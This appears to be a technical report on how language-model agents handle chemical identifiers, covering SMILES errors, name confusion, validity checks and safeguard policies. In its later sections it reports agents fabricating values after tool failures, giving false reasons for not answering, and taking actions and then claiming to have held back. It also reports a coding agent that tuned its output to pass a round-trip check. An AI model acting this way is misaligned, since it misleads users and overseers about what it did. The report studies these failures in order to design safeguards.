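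*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models with publicly available weights on 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. The questions ask a model to count features such as rings, give the positions of the atoms involved, or write a molecule with specified features. A program can check every answer exactly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 46.8% on counting, 42.5% on positions and 53.7% on writing molecules.

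Writing structures was the easiest task in MolecularIQ but the hardest in MolLangBench, probably because MolecularIQ accepts any molecule that fits the request. If a question asks for a molecule with a secondary amine, thousands of answers are correct. An agent that needs the structure of one particular substance faces the harder task, as in MolLangBench.

The scores are also low partly because some questions ask for up to five features at once, and one error makes the whole answer wrong. Badly formatted answers explain little of the low scores. For the leading models, often 80% to 90% of answers had the right form, such as a whole number or a valid SMILES, but far fewer were correct. A validity check would have let most of the wrong answers through.

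### The same molecule written in another order

A program that reads a SMILES string builds the same molecule whichever atom comes first. Language models are less consistent. Bartmann and colleagues illustrate the possible variations with nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3:

| What changes | SMILES |
|---|---|
| Standard form | `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` |
| The order of the atoms | `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` |
| The ring's double bonds written out | `NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1` |
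| The digit that marks the ring | `NC(=O)c8cccnc8` |

All three kinds of change lowered the accuracy of all ten leading models on the counting and position questions. The last change, replacing 1 with 8, affects neither the order of the atoms nor the bonds, so the drop it caused suggests that the models rely partly on familiar sequences of characters.

Bartmann and colleagues also found evidence that the models do more than match patterns. A model could guess a count from the general look of a string, but it has to find the atoms to give their positions. The leading models were only slightly less accurate when asked for positions, so most of their correct counts probably came from locating the right atoms.

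Runcie and colleagues tested models on several tasks using structure strings with the atoms in standard order and in random order. The table shows the percentage correct for each order, with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro at their highest reasoning settings.

| Task | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the molecule | 29, then 28 | 44, then 33 | 30, then 10 |
| Count the bonds between two marked atoms | 89, then 56 | 72, then 54 | 67, then 52 |
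| Write the product of a simple reaction | 56, then 64 | 62, then 49 | 53, then 38 |

In each cell, the first figure is for the standard order and the second for a random one.

The bond-counting task exaggerates the effect. In the standard form, the string always began at one of the two marked atoms, so a model could often find the answer by counting along the text. A random order removed that shortcut.

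o3-mini correctly named 29 molecules from the standard strings and 28 from the random ones, but only 16 molecules were in both groups. It named the other 25 correctly from one string but not the other. Some of these differences may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Either way, one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will name the same molecule correctly next time.

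Runcie and colleagues also gave models two strings for the same molecule and asked them to match the atoms in one to the atoms in the other, which cheminformatics software does routinely. When both strings listed the atoms in random order, o3-mini matched every atom correctly for half of the molecules and GPT-4o for none.

Language models can misread stereochemistry in SMILES because the symbols depend on atom order. SMILES marks a stereocentre with `@` if the neighbouring atoms run anticlockwise in the order the string lists them, and with `@@` if they run clockwise. The amino acid L-alanine can therefore be written `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` or `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O`, and both strings describe the same molecule. The labels R and S in systematic names instead follow a fixed ranking of the neighbours, so L-alanine is S in both cases. Bartmann and colleagues found models that treated the `@` symbols as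 if they directly indicated R or S. A model that does this could write the mirror image of a drug, or report a mismatch between two descriptions of the same drug.

### From a structure to facts about a drug

Even a model that reads a structure correctly may not connect it with what it has learned about the substance. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested this with a benchmark called ChemIDBench. They started with 3,025 drugs from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules, and removed salts, mixtures, duplicates and entries without a usable record of what the drug treats, which left 896. They asked seven open models the same questions about each drug, identifying it once by its common name, once by its IUPAC name and once by its SMILES. The models had between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

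The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Question | Common name | IUPAC name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | What does the drug treat? | 38.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| | Does it contain a benzene ring? | 76.7 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | What does the drug treat? | 39.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| | Does it contain a benzene ring? | 65.5 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
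| Qwen2-72B | What does the drug treat? | 43.5 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| | Does it contain a benzene ring? | 71.0 | 88.6 | 84.3 |

In all seven models, the common name worked best for questions about a drug's use, but the SMILES was 13.3 to 28.3 percentage points better than the common name for detecting benzene rings. SMILES therefore gives the model information about the structure but makes other facts about the drug harder to retrieve.

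Models did almost as badly with IUPAC names as with SMILES on medical use. A new molecule may have only a systematic name generated by software, and a model may fail to connect that name with what it learned about the same compound under a common name or company code.

Saadi and Wang tested in two ways whether the models had simply failed to recognise the drugs. First, they showed a model a SMILES with one right name and one wrong name and asked which was right. They did this three times for each drug, with a different wrong name each time. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B chose correctly all three times for 576 drugs, but for these it gave the right use in only 4.0% of cases from the SMILES, compared with 42.7% from the name. The 576 probably include some drugs that the model didn't recognise, because guessing would produce three correct answers for about one drug in eight.

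The second test was stricter, because the model had to write the drug's name from the SMILES. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B did this correctly for 62 drugs. It gave the right use for 25 of them when asked by name, but for only 2 when asked by SMILES. This is good evidence that this model can recognise a drug from its SMILES and still fail to give its use. The gap was smaller for ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, an older version, which gave the right use for 14 of 72 drugs by name and 6 by SMILES. The general-purpose models each named only one to seven drugs, too few for a useful comparison.

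Putting the common name beside the SMILES recovered 91.8% to 99.4% of the lost accuracy in the six models with reported results. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B's accuracy on medical use rose from 2.1% to 36.3%, almost as high as with the name alone. When the name and the SMILES belonged to different drugs, answers about medical use mostly followed the name.

Saadi and Wang then added questions about what each drug acts on in the body, how it works and how it is classified. Adding the drug's name from a database lookup again recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the models had to work out the name from the SMILES, they succeeded for only 0.1% to 12.0% of the drugs. An agent that keeps the registry's preferred name beside the structure string doesn't have to work out the name.

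An experiment supports the view that the models had stored the facts but couldn't retrieve them from the SMILES. The team ran each model once with a drug's name and once with its SMILES, then copied part of the internal state from the name run into the SMILES run. This made the correct answer much more probable, closing at least 76% of the gap between the two runs in every model at the most effective layer. Copying the state from a run about a different drug didn't help.

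Training can also strengthen the link between a molecule's SMILES and what the model knows about it. Saadi and Wang trained a small add-on for each molecule that made the model respond to the SMILES alone as it would with the name present. With these add-ons, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B retrieved an average of 0.87 facts per molecule, up from 0.05. But each add-on covers one molecule and depends on what the model already knows about its name, so the method can't supply facts about a newly made compound.

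### How far do the results apply to newer models?

The accuracy figures may already be out of date. The newest models in the studies with full model lists appeared in late 2025, and most of the models in ChemIDBench are from 2024. Models can improve quickly. In Runcie and colleagues' naming test, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0%, while the January 2025 version of o3-mini scored 29%. Bartmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models already scored too high on many of ChemIQ's tasks for those tasks to distinguish between them.

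More reasoning can also raise the same model's scores. o3-mini named 10%, 18% and 29% of the molecules at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. GPT-OSS 120B's score on MolecularIQ rose from 26.5% at its medium setting to 47.5% at high. The gains may have a limit, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's naming scores showed no clear upward trend across its three largest reasoning allowances (42%, 35% and 44%).

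The finding that models only weakly link structures to medical facts may be the least certain to apply to newer models, because Saadi and Wang tested no large reasoning model. Such a model could first work out the drug's name from the SMILES and then recall what the drug treats, much as their database lookup did. Its success would depend on how often it got the name right, since a wrong name would lead it to facts about another drug.

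Errors in writing exact structures seem more persistent. GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in these studies, still got more than half of the molecules wrong when Wang and colleagues tested it on attaching named groups to a scaffold. That task is narrower than naming a molecule or recalling its structure, so the result doesn't measure GPT-5.5's accuracy on either.

Programs generate and check the questions in both ChemIQ and MolecularIQ, so a developer can test the current model on new questions about molecules like those the agent will handle. The questions should include strings that list atoms in random order and pairs of stereoisomers. A test that used only standard strings without stereochemistry would probably overestimate the model's accuracy on strings from suppliers and laboratory records.

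## Does falling back to structure strings bring the original error back?

Name confusion returns if a language model writes the structure string from a name, because the model still has to decide which substance the name means. The model can also get the structure wrong. A string exported from a chemist's drawing avoids both problems, because nobody has to interpret a name. Strings that a program copies from a document or parses from a systematic name are usually safer than ones a model writes, but they can still describe the wrong substance.

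No published study appears to have measured how often an agent's fallback confuses two names, so the evidence comes from tests of the separate steps.

### Strings that a model writes from a name

To turn "antazoline" into a structure string, a model has to identify the drug and then write its structure. If it identifies the wrong drug, it may write a correct string for that drug. The small model that described naphazoline's mechanisms when asked about antazoline might well have written naphazoline's structure too. If the model identifies the right drug but makes a mistake in the structure, the string describes a different molecule, which may not exist.

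A registry search probably catches slips more often than it catches name confusion. A slip in a large molecule usually gives a structure that no registry lists, so the search finds nothing and the agent has a reason to stop. After name confusion, the search finds a real drug with a complete record.

The models in the previous section wrote the correct structure for a common name about 29% to 57% of the time, but those figures don't separate the two kinds of error. Accuracy in a real fallback is probably lower, because the agent falls back only when the registry has no entry, and the missing names tend to be rare ones that seldom appear in the model's training data. An invented name such as "dimicillin" has no correct structure, and a model that treats it as a penicillin might write the structure of ampicillin.

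At least one existing system uses this kind of fallback. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemEAGLE, which extracts chemical reactions from published diagrams. To find the structure for a reagent's name, it tries a list of common abbreviations, then PubChem, then the name-conversion program OPSIN. If all three fail, it queries a language model and accepts any answer that standard chemistry software can parse, so it would accept a well-formed structure of the wrong reagent.

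### Strings that a program copies, parses or exports

Copying a string from a document doesn't require interpreting a name, but it matters whether a program or a language model does the copying. In ChemEAGLE, a program normally does it. Recognition software reads each drawn molecule, and a program prints a number beside it. The language model then replies with the number, for example to say that molecule 5 is the product, and a program copies the structure.

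In tests with three language models, 91% to 98% of the copied structures were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of those the model wrote itself. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of copying, because the model may have written mainly the structures that the software had failed to read. But a second result also suggests that copying is more reliable. Chen and colleagues gave the same tools to two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, which composed their own answers. The agents had written or edited 71% to 79% of the incorrect reactants and products in their output.

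An agent can also mix up labels when copying. Chemists often label the compounds in a paper 3a, 3b and so on, and an agent that picks the wrong label will make an exact copy of the wrong structure. When Chen and colleagues removed the printed numbers and gave the model coordinates instead, the share of molecules taken from the wrong reaction rose from 1.8% to 3.4%.

OPSIN converts a systematic name into a structure by fixed rules. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *NISPO*, cite results from its original publication, in which 99.8% of the structures it returned were correct and it found the correct structure for 98.7% to 99.2% of the names. Out of 1,000 such names, it would return a wrong structure for about two and no structure for about six to eleven. Missing structures are the better kind of failure because an agent can recognise them more easily than wrong ones.

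OPSIN doesn't check whether the name belongs to the intended substance. If a language model made up the wrong systematic name from a common name, OPSIN will convert that wrong name into a structure. The agent therefore needs to check who or what wrote the name.

Exporting a string from a drawing program or a company's registration system is the safest of these routes. The software reads the atoms and bonds directly, so the main risks are that someone drew the structure wrongly or selected the wrong entry.

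An image of a drawing is much less reliable than the drawing file, because software must first recognise the structure. On two sets of images from the literature, the specialist tool in ChemEAGLE read 81.9% and 70.2% of the structures correctly. General-purpose models that wrote SMILES from the same images got at most 32.1% right.

### How a small slip produces another substance

SMILES uses very few characters for each atom, so losing or moving one character can turn the string for one real substance into the string for another. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO`. Dropping one `C` gives `CO`, which is methanol, a poison. All the altered strings in the table are valid SMILES.

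| Intended substance | What happens to the string | Result | Same formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, `CCO` | It loses one `C` | `CO`, methanol | No |
| Ethanol, `CCO` | The last two letters change places | `COC`, dimethyl ether, a flammable gas | Yes |
| Benzene, `c1ccccc1` | Software converts it to capitals | `C1CCCCC1`, cyclohexane | No |
| Escitalopram | It loses `@@` | Citalopram | Yes |
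| Escitalopram | It loses one `@` | The mirror image of escitalopram | Yes |

The full string for escitalopram is

`CN(C)CCC[C@@]1(C2=C(CO1)C=C(C=C2)C#N)C3=CC=C(C=C3)F`

Without the `@@`, the string no longer distinguishes escitalopram from its mirror image, and databases use that structure for citalopram, an equal mixture of the two. Losing the symbols therefore brings back the confusion between Lexapro (escitalopram) and Celexa (citalopram). A patient given 20 mg of citalopram instead of 20 mg of escitalopram would get only about 10 mg of escitalopram.

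The names "citalopram" and "escitalopram" differ by two letters, and the two drugs' structure strings can differ by two symbols, so a string is about as easy to corrupt as a name. But chemistry software reads every symbol in a string exactly, whereas an approximate name search may accept "citalopram" as a match for "escitalopram".

Stereochemistry can also be lost without a copying error. Baskaran and colleagues note that some forms of SMILES leave it out, and that people unfamiliar with the notation may not notice. An agent that retrieved one of these SMILES strings from escitalopram's own database record could pass on the string for citalopram.

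### Why a valid string can be wrong

A validity check tests whether a string describes a possible molecule. It checks that the parentheses pair up, every ring closes and no atom has too many bonds. `CO` passes because it describes methanol, a real compound, even if the requester wanted ethanol.

Converting the string to a canonical form doesn't help. Software correctly converts `CO` into methanol's InChIKey, `OKKJLVBELUTLKV-UHFFFAOYSA-N`, and a search for that key returns methanol's record. The conversion may even make the mistake harder to notice, because the agent has a valid identifier and a complete record, as it would after a correct lookup.

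In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) show how much validity and correctness can differ. They gave GPT-4 ten examples, then asked it to write molecules that matched text descriptions. It used SMILES in one version of the test and SELFIES, a notation in which every sequence of permitted symbols describes a valid molecule, in the other. The table divides the answers into three groups, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

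| | SMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28.0% | 17.9% |
| Valid but wrong | 61.9% | 82.1% |
| Invalid | 10.1% | 0% |

Using SELFIES eliminated invalid answers but also produced fewer correct ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model did worse partly because it was trained on far more SMILES than SELFIES. The change is harmful for an agent that checks identity because more of the answers are wrong and none of the wrong ones causes an error message.

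They also asked language models to repair invalid strings. When GPT-3.5 corrected its own output, the share of valid strings rose from 88.7% to 96.7%, but the share of exactly correct ones rose only from 13.9% to 14.1%, or about one more correct answer for every 40 strings that became valid.

The paper's own method, SmiSelf, repairs strings by fixed rules. In one example, a damaged string for aspirin has an extra closing parenthesis and a carbon with too many bonds. SmiSelf ignores the parenthesis and changes a double bond to a single one, which gives aspirin.

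The same rule can produce the wrong molecule if the string is damaged differently. If the string for the solvent tert-butanol, `CC(C)(C)O`, loses its second opening parenthesis, it becomes `CC(C)C)O`, which is invalid. Ignoring the unmatched closing parenthesis gives `CC(C)CO`, which is isobutanol, another alcohol with the same formula. A researcher looking for ideas for new molecules may be happy with any valid structure, but an error message would be more useful to an agent that needs one particular substance.

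Valid but wrong structures are also harder for other safeguards to catch. ChemEAGLE gives each extracted reaction a confidence score. Among the reactions it extracted wrongly, 14% of those with a misread structure received a high score, compared with 1% of those with a variable group left unfilled.

### Which checks are independent of the first error?

A check helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original error. Suppose a model writes the wrong structure 20% of the time and a check misses a quarter of those errors. Then 5% of the strings are wrong and undetected. But if the check relies on the same mistaken link between name and structure that caused the errors, it could miss nearly all of them, leaving close to 20% of the strings wrong and undetected.

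One proposed check uses software to convert the string into a systematic name, convert the name back into a structure and compare the result with the original structure. The structures matched for 98.1% of 103 million PubChem molecules when NISPO, a program that Runcie and colleagues built, generated the names. They matched for 99.0% with the names already listed in PubChem, which come from a commercial program.

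These figures measure how well the software converts structures, not whether a structure was the intended one. The software converts `CO` to "methanol" and back to `CO`, so the structure passes even if the requester wanted ethanol. Since right and wrong structures pass at much the same rate, a pass is almost no evidence that the agent has the right substance.

The two programs in this round trip aren't fully independent either. An AI coding agent wrote NISPO and kept revising it to produce names that OPSIN would convert back correctly, so some names use forms that OPSIN accepts but chemists don't consider standard, such as "alpha-oxotryptamin" without its final "e". A successful round trip therefore doesn't show that a chemist or another program would accept the name.

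A round trip is more useful if the agent compares the resulting name with the one originally requested. If it asks a model for antazoline's structure string and a registry lists that string under "naphazoline", the mismatch reveals the error. The second name has to come from the registry, because a model that confuses two drugs could make the same mistake when converting the string back to a name.

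Comparing the formula or molecular weight detects some errors. It would distinguish ethanol (C2H6O) from methanol (CH4O), and antazoline (C17H19N3) from naphazoline (C14H14N2). It can't distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether, tert-butanol from isobutanol, or escitalopram from citalopram. Of the errors that remained in ChemEAGLE's output, 17% involved only stereochemistry, which a formula doesn't record. Another 11% involved only a counter-ion, which the agent could detect by comparing the formula of the whole salt.

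The formula must come from a separate source, such as a supplier's label or a measurement on the sample. A formula calculated from the string will always match the string, and one the model recalls from the name may repeat the model's error about the name.

Databases copy from one another, so two that agree aren't necessarily independent. Both may contain a wrong structure that one copied from the other. Baskaran and colleagues warn that errors spread this way.

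Showing the structure to a person who knows what the substance should look like is probably the best of these checks. Baskaran and colleagues recommend redrawing a SMILES to see whether it gives the expected structure and level of detail. A drawing is also safer than the raw string, since a reader could easily mistake `CO` for carbon monoxide.

Chen and colleagues measured something similar when four chemists checked and corrected all of ChemEAGLE's output. The corrected records were 99.4% accurate and took about 11 minutes per diagram, compared with 98.4% and about 34 minutes when the same chemists extracted the reactions from scratch. They did the checking first, so any familiarity with the diagrams would have helped them when they worked from scratch.

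Those chemists could compare every structure with the published diagram. In a fallback, the requester may have only their own knowledge to check the structure against. A chemist who made the compound would probably spot a misplaced group, but a pharmacist who asked for escitalopram might not notice that the drawing lacks the wedge-shaped bond that marks its stereochemistry. A program can help by displaying a note beside the drawing that the structure has a stereocentre with no specified arrangement.

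### Can a model tell when a name and a structure don't match?

A developer might instead ask a second language model to check the first one's work, but the second model could confuse a name in the same way. In the tests with made-up drug names, models from several developers treated an invented name as real more often when it had a familiar ending.

Saadi and Wang tested whether models could detect a mismatch directly by showing them a SMILES with a drug name and asking whether the name correctly identified the structure. Some names were right, some belonged to structurally similar drugs, and others belonged to drugs that were usually less than half or more than twice the size. In a separate test, the model had to choose between the right name and the name of a similar drug, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the results as percentages.

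| Model | Right names accepted | Similar drugs' names rejected | Very different drugs' names rejected | Right choice between two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 93.6 | 36.9 | 84.3 | 73.9 |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 65.5 | 43.1 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.5 | 38.6 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3 | 17.5 | 28.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 91.7 | 22.2 | 47.0 | 65.5 |

The models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the wrong names that belonged to similar drugs. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B had the highest rate, but it also rejected 34.5% of the right names, so it was only slightly more likely to reject a wrong name than a right one.

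ChemDFM-v2.0-14B was the best at telling right names from wrong ones. If it checked 1,000 pairs, 100 of which wrongly had the name of a similar drug, then at the rates in the table it would flag about 37 of the wrong pairs and miss 63. It would also flag about 58 of the 900 correct pairs, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

Saadi and Wang chose the incorrect names in their test based on how similar the drugs' structures were, not on how the names look or sound. The test is still relevant to name confusion, because drugs of one class often have similar structures and names with the same ending. But it doesn't show how well the models would do on pairs chosen because their names are similar.

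A related experiment suggests that the name interferes with the check. The team gave six models the SMILES of one drug, told them it was "known as" another drug and asked for the molecule's common name. The models repeated the wrong name in 60.4% to 86.8% of cases and gave the right one in no more than 1.0%. But when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, they mostly answered correctly for the structure. An agent that combined such answers could describe a nonexistent drug, with the name and medical use of one drug and the rings of another.

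It might help to hide the name from the second model, ask it only about the structure and let a program compare its answers with a record. Today's leading models are newer than the ones in these experiments and may detect more mismatches.

Larger general-purpose models from early 2025 also had trouble finding chemical errors. For *MolErr2Fix*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected model-written descriptions of 525 molecules and had chemists mark 1,193 errors in them. They then gave other models a molecule's SMILES with its flawed description and asked which of six error types the description contained. Grok-3 did best. It found 76.8% of the error types present, and 58.7% of the types it reported were correct. GPT-4o scored 52.3% and 49.8% on the same measures.

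Correcting the errors was much harder. Even when the models were shown exactly which words were wrong, the best one gave a correction equivalent to the chemists' in only 12.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. Checking a written description differs from checking a name, but both require a model to compare text with a structure. A second model could still be useful for flagging possible errors, but these results give little reason to trust it when it finds none.

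### When a string is the best identity available

Structure strings are still a reasonable choice for a new small molecule. Suppose a chemist draws a compound she has just made, confirms its structure by measurement and exports a string that includes the stereochemistry. The compound has no registry number or common name, so the string is its most precise identifier. The agent can send it to another laboratory, where no one will have to interpret a name.

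A systematic name generated from the drawing would be a less useful identifier than a standard InChI. Standard InChIs for the same structure would match, but NISPO's name for a structure usually differs from the one in a database, so a text search could fail to find it.

Baskaran and colleagues recommend reporting at least two identifiers for a new compound, including a SMILES or an InChI, and stating which one is primary. Readers will know which to trust if the identifiers later disagree. The second identifier is a useful check only if it has a separate origin. An InChI calculated from a damaged SMILES will repeat the damage, but a name the chemist wrote independently could reveal it.

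In one article, for example, ChemEAGLE inferred from a diagram that certain starting materials carried a group at position 4. The article's text gave the same compounds systematic names that put the group at position 5. Software converted those names into structures, which ChemEAGLE used to correct the ones from the diagram.

### Why a string can't settle the identity of an extract, a protein or a polymer

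An ordinary structure string describes one arrangement of atoms or a fixed list of arrangements. An extract, a glycosylated protein and a polymer grade each contain many kinds of molecule in particular proportions, so the agent can have a correct string and still order or describe the wrong substance.

If an agent uses a structure string for ginkgolide B to represent ginkgo leaf extract, for example, even a chemist who looked at the structure drawn from it would confirm that it shows ginkgolide B. The string correctly describes that compound, so only comparing it with the original request can reveal the mistake.

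Joining the SMILES of every known constituent with dots doesn't solve the problem. The resulting string would omit the amounts and any constituents that nobody has identified, and it would be the same for many extracts made with different solvents.

A program could in principle write out every atom of one molecule of the antibody trastuzumab, including one particular sugar chain on each heavy chain, but that string would describe only one of the many versions in the vial. A string without the sugars would describe a molecule that is rare or absent in the product. Neither string would distinguish Herceptin from its biosimilars. Insulin is simpler because it normally has no sugar chains. A string can describe its structure exactly, but not the brand or how quickly the injection acts.

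With polymers, even comparing molecular weights can mislead. An agent might substitute a single compound, nonaethylene glycol, for PEG 400. Its molecular weight of 414.49 is within 4% of the 400 in the grade's name, so a program that allowed a 5% difference would accept it. A BigSMILES string would describe the right family of chains, but it wouldn't distinguish PEG 400 from PEG 3350.

The accuracy figures for strings don't apply to these substances either. Runcie and colleagues tested NISPO only on single molecules with at most 50 non-hydrogen atoms, and Saadi and Wang's drug set contained no mixtures.

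## What should the safeguard do when no identifier is available?

An agent whose lookup fails or returns a code too broad for the task has five options. It can refuse the request, ask the requester, proceed with a warning, proceed silently on a fallback such as a structure string, or take only steps it can undo. No published study appears to have compared these policies on chemical or drug names, so the evidence comes mostly from hospital alerts and general tests of tool-using agents.

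### The case for each policy

Refusing makes most sense when an error could injure someone and nobody is available to answer a question. It is also the easiest policy to program. But it blocks legitimate work. A laboratory that makes new compounds would get "not found" for every one of them, so an agent that refused each time would be useless there, even though the chemists have drawings and measurements. Refusal may also lead a frustrated user to enter the nearest registered name, which is dangerous because the order would then go out with a genuine identifier for the wrong substance.

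The safeguard can get some information only by asking. For example, the requester may be the only person who knows which grade of PEG an experiment needs. But a question can delay an order overnight, and the person who receives it may be a purchasing clerk who doesn't know the answer.

A warning lets the work continue and leaves the decision to a person. It is reasonable when a mistake has minor consequences and is easy to notice, as when a literature search returns papers about the wrong clay.

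Proceeding on a fallback is best when the fallback is more precise than any registry code. The main example is a structure exported from a chemist's own drawing of a new small molecule.

The agent can make progress before anyone has settled the substance's identity by taking only reversible steps, such as drafting the order, comparing suppliers and collecting data sheets. But some steps only look reversible. For example, if the agent sends an unpatented structure to an outside supplier, it can't take the disclosure back.

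### Why people dismiss warnings

Doctors override many of the alerts that prescribing software shows them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts about allergies, drug interactions, doses and similar problems. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020.

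Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of these overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already tolerated the combination. But an alert that doctors rightly override can still do harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss true alarms. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that acceptance falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If that is a relative fall, doctors who accepted half of the first alerts would accept about 17% of the fourth.

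Software can make an alert harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that a system at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
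| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The system assigned different kinds of problem to different levels, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reminder that stops 1% of flagged prescriptions is little better than no reminder.

The same system sent some of the doctors' written reasons to a pharmacist, but released the prescription if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. An order with an open question about identity should instead stay unsent until somebody answers.

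None of these alerts concerned the identity of a substance, and people may pay more attention to a rare, specific question. Still, the figures are a good reason not to rely on warnings for anything serious.

### What agents do when a lookup fails

Language models often carry on after a tool fails, particularly if the tool's response looks normal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance or a patient's haemoglobin value, and made the tool fail every time. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool's output didn't support or gave a false reason for not answering. With a typical deployment prompt, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest.

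The rate of dishonest responses depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. When the output had the status "error", none of the responses with that prompt were dishonest. When the output had the status "ok" but no usable value, the rate ranged from 3.5% for text cut off before the value to 45.3% for a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]". It was 8.1% for an empty result. A coarse identifier such as PEG's CAS number, `25322-68-3`, could be worse than a placeholder because it looks normal.

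Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, which reduced the share of dishonest responses to 0.87%. A program can read that line and block any action that follows "FAILED". It should also block the action if the line is missing, because 46% to 49% of the responses that omitted it contained fabrications. The tools in this experiment were artificial, and most of the results come from one model. Three other models also fabricated more when the prompt required them to rely on the tool's output.

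The wording of a failure message matters too. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to 557 questions from a searchable copy of Wikipedia and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then declined to answer, averaged over two sets of questions.

| What the search tool returned | Declined to answer |
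|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 28% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 50% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 57% |
| The explanation and a suggestion to search again or answer "unknown" | 81% |

The low-confidence warning made almost no difference. A registry search that lists similar drug names under a cautious heading has the same weakness, so the safeguard should leave near matches out of its answer when a lookup fails.

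The failure message had little effect on larger and newer models. Given the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer only 3.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.4%. They usually answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or evasive on about 43%. The automatic scoring probably counted some right answers as wrong. An instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's general behaviour, raised the share they declined to only 17.3%.

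*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop before acting when they should. It used 263 generated pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in a single detail, such as a missing parameter. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other. Averaged over 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

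The results varied with the reason for stopping. The highest score for any model was 76.1% of pairs when a tool failed, 69.4% when a parameter was missing, 53.3% when the action was ambiguous and 40.0% when pieces of evidence conflicted. A registry record that contradicts the request is conflicting evidence, so comparing the two may be one of the hardest parts of an identifier check to leave to a model.

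Agents were no better at stopping before actions that changed something, such as sending money, than before writing a report. When the reason to stop emerged only while the agent was working, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Newer models are now available, but the results for Opus 5.5 give little reason to assume that the problem is solved. An ordinary program should therefore control the tools that send orders or change records, whatever the model writes.

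### Typed lookup results

The lookup should return a typed result that states what kind of match it found, never just a code. Four types cover the cases in this field.

| Result | Meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | One record, specific enough for the task | Aspirin, for a chemical order | Compare the record with the request, then act |
| Coarse | One record that covers substances the task must keep apart | PEG, for a chemical order | Find the missing details |
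| Several | Two or more records fit the name | "Lime" | Use the purpose to choose, or ask |
| None | This search found no record | A molecule made last week | Check the spelling, other registries and any structure |

If the registry is offline, the software should report an error instead of "none", because an outage is not evidence about the substance.

A program can recognise many coarse results by rule. Warning signs include a record for a polymer, mixture or natural material, a stereocentre with no specified arrangement, and a code that links to several substances (PEG's CAS number links to 52). Whether a result is coarse also depends on the task. The record for the dissolved PFOS ion is exact for a river sample but coarse for weighing out a salt, so the lookup needs the purpose of the request as an input.

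A rule that is too sensitive leads to needless questions. Chandradevan and colleagues tested detectors for searches that had failed to find what was needed. The most sensitive detector caught 61% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 71% in the other, but it also blocked 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A detector of coarse records would involve a similar trade-off.

When a result is coarse, its code should not go in the field that the ordering software reads. For a request for PEG, the lookup could return:

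```
original wording   "500 g PEG for the coating test"
result             coarse
order code         (blank)
related code       CAS 25322-68-3, covers many grades
search             exact name, public substance registry
missing            average molecular weight, end groups
```

### The procedure

The steps below are a proposal based on this evidence and on the earlier cases. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

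1. Save the requester's exact words.
2. Look up the name and return a typed result.
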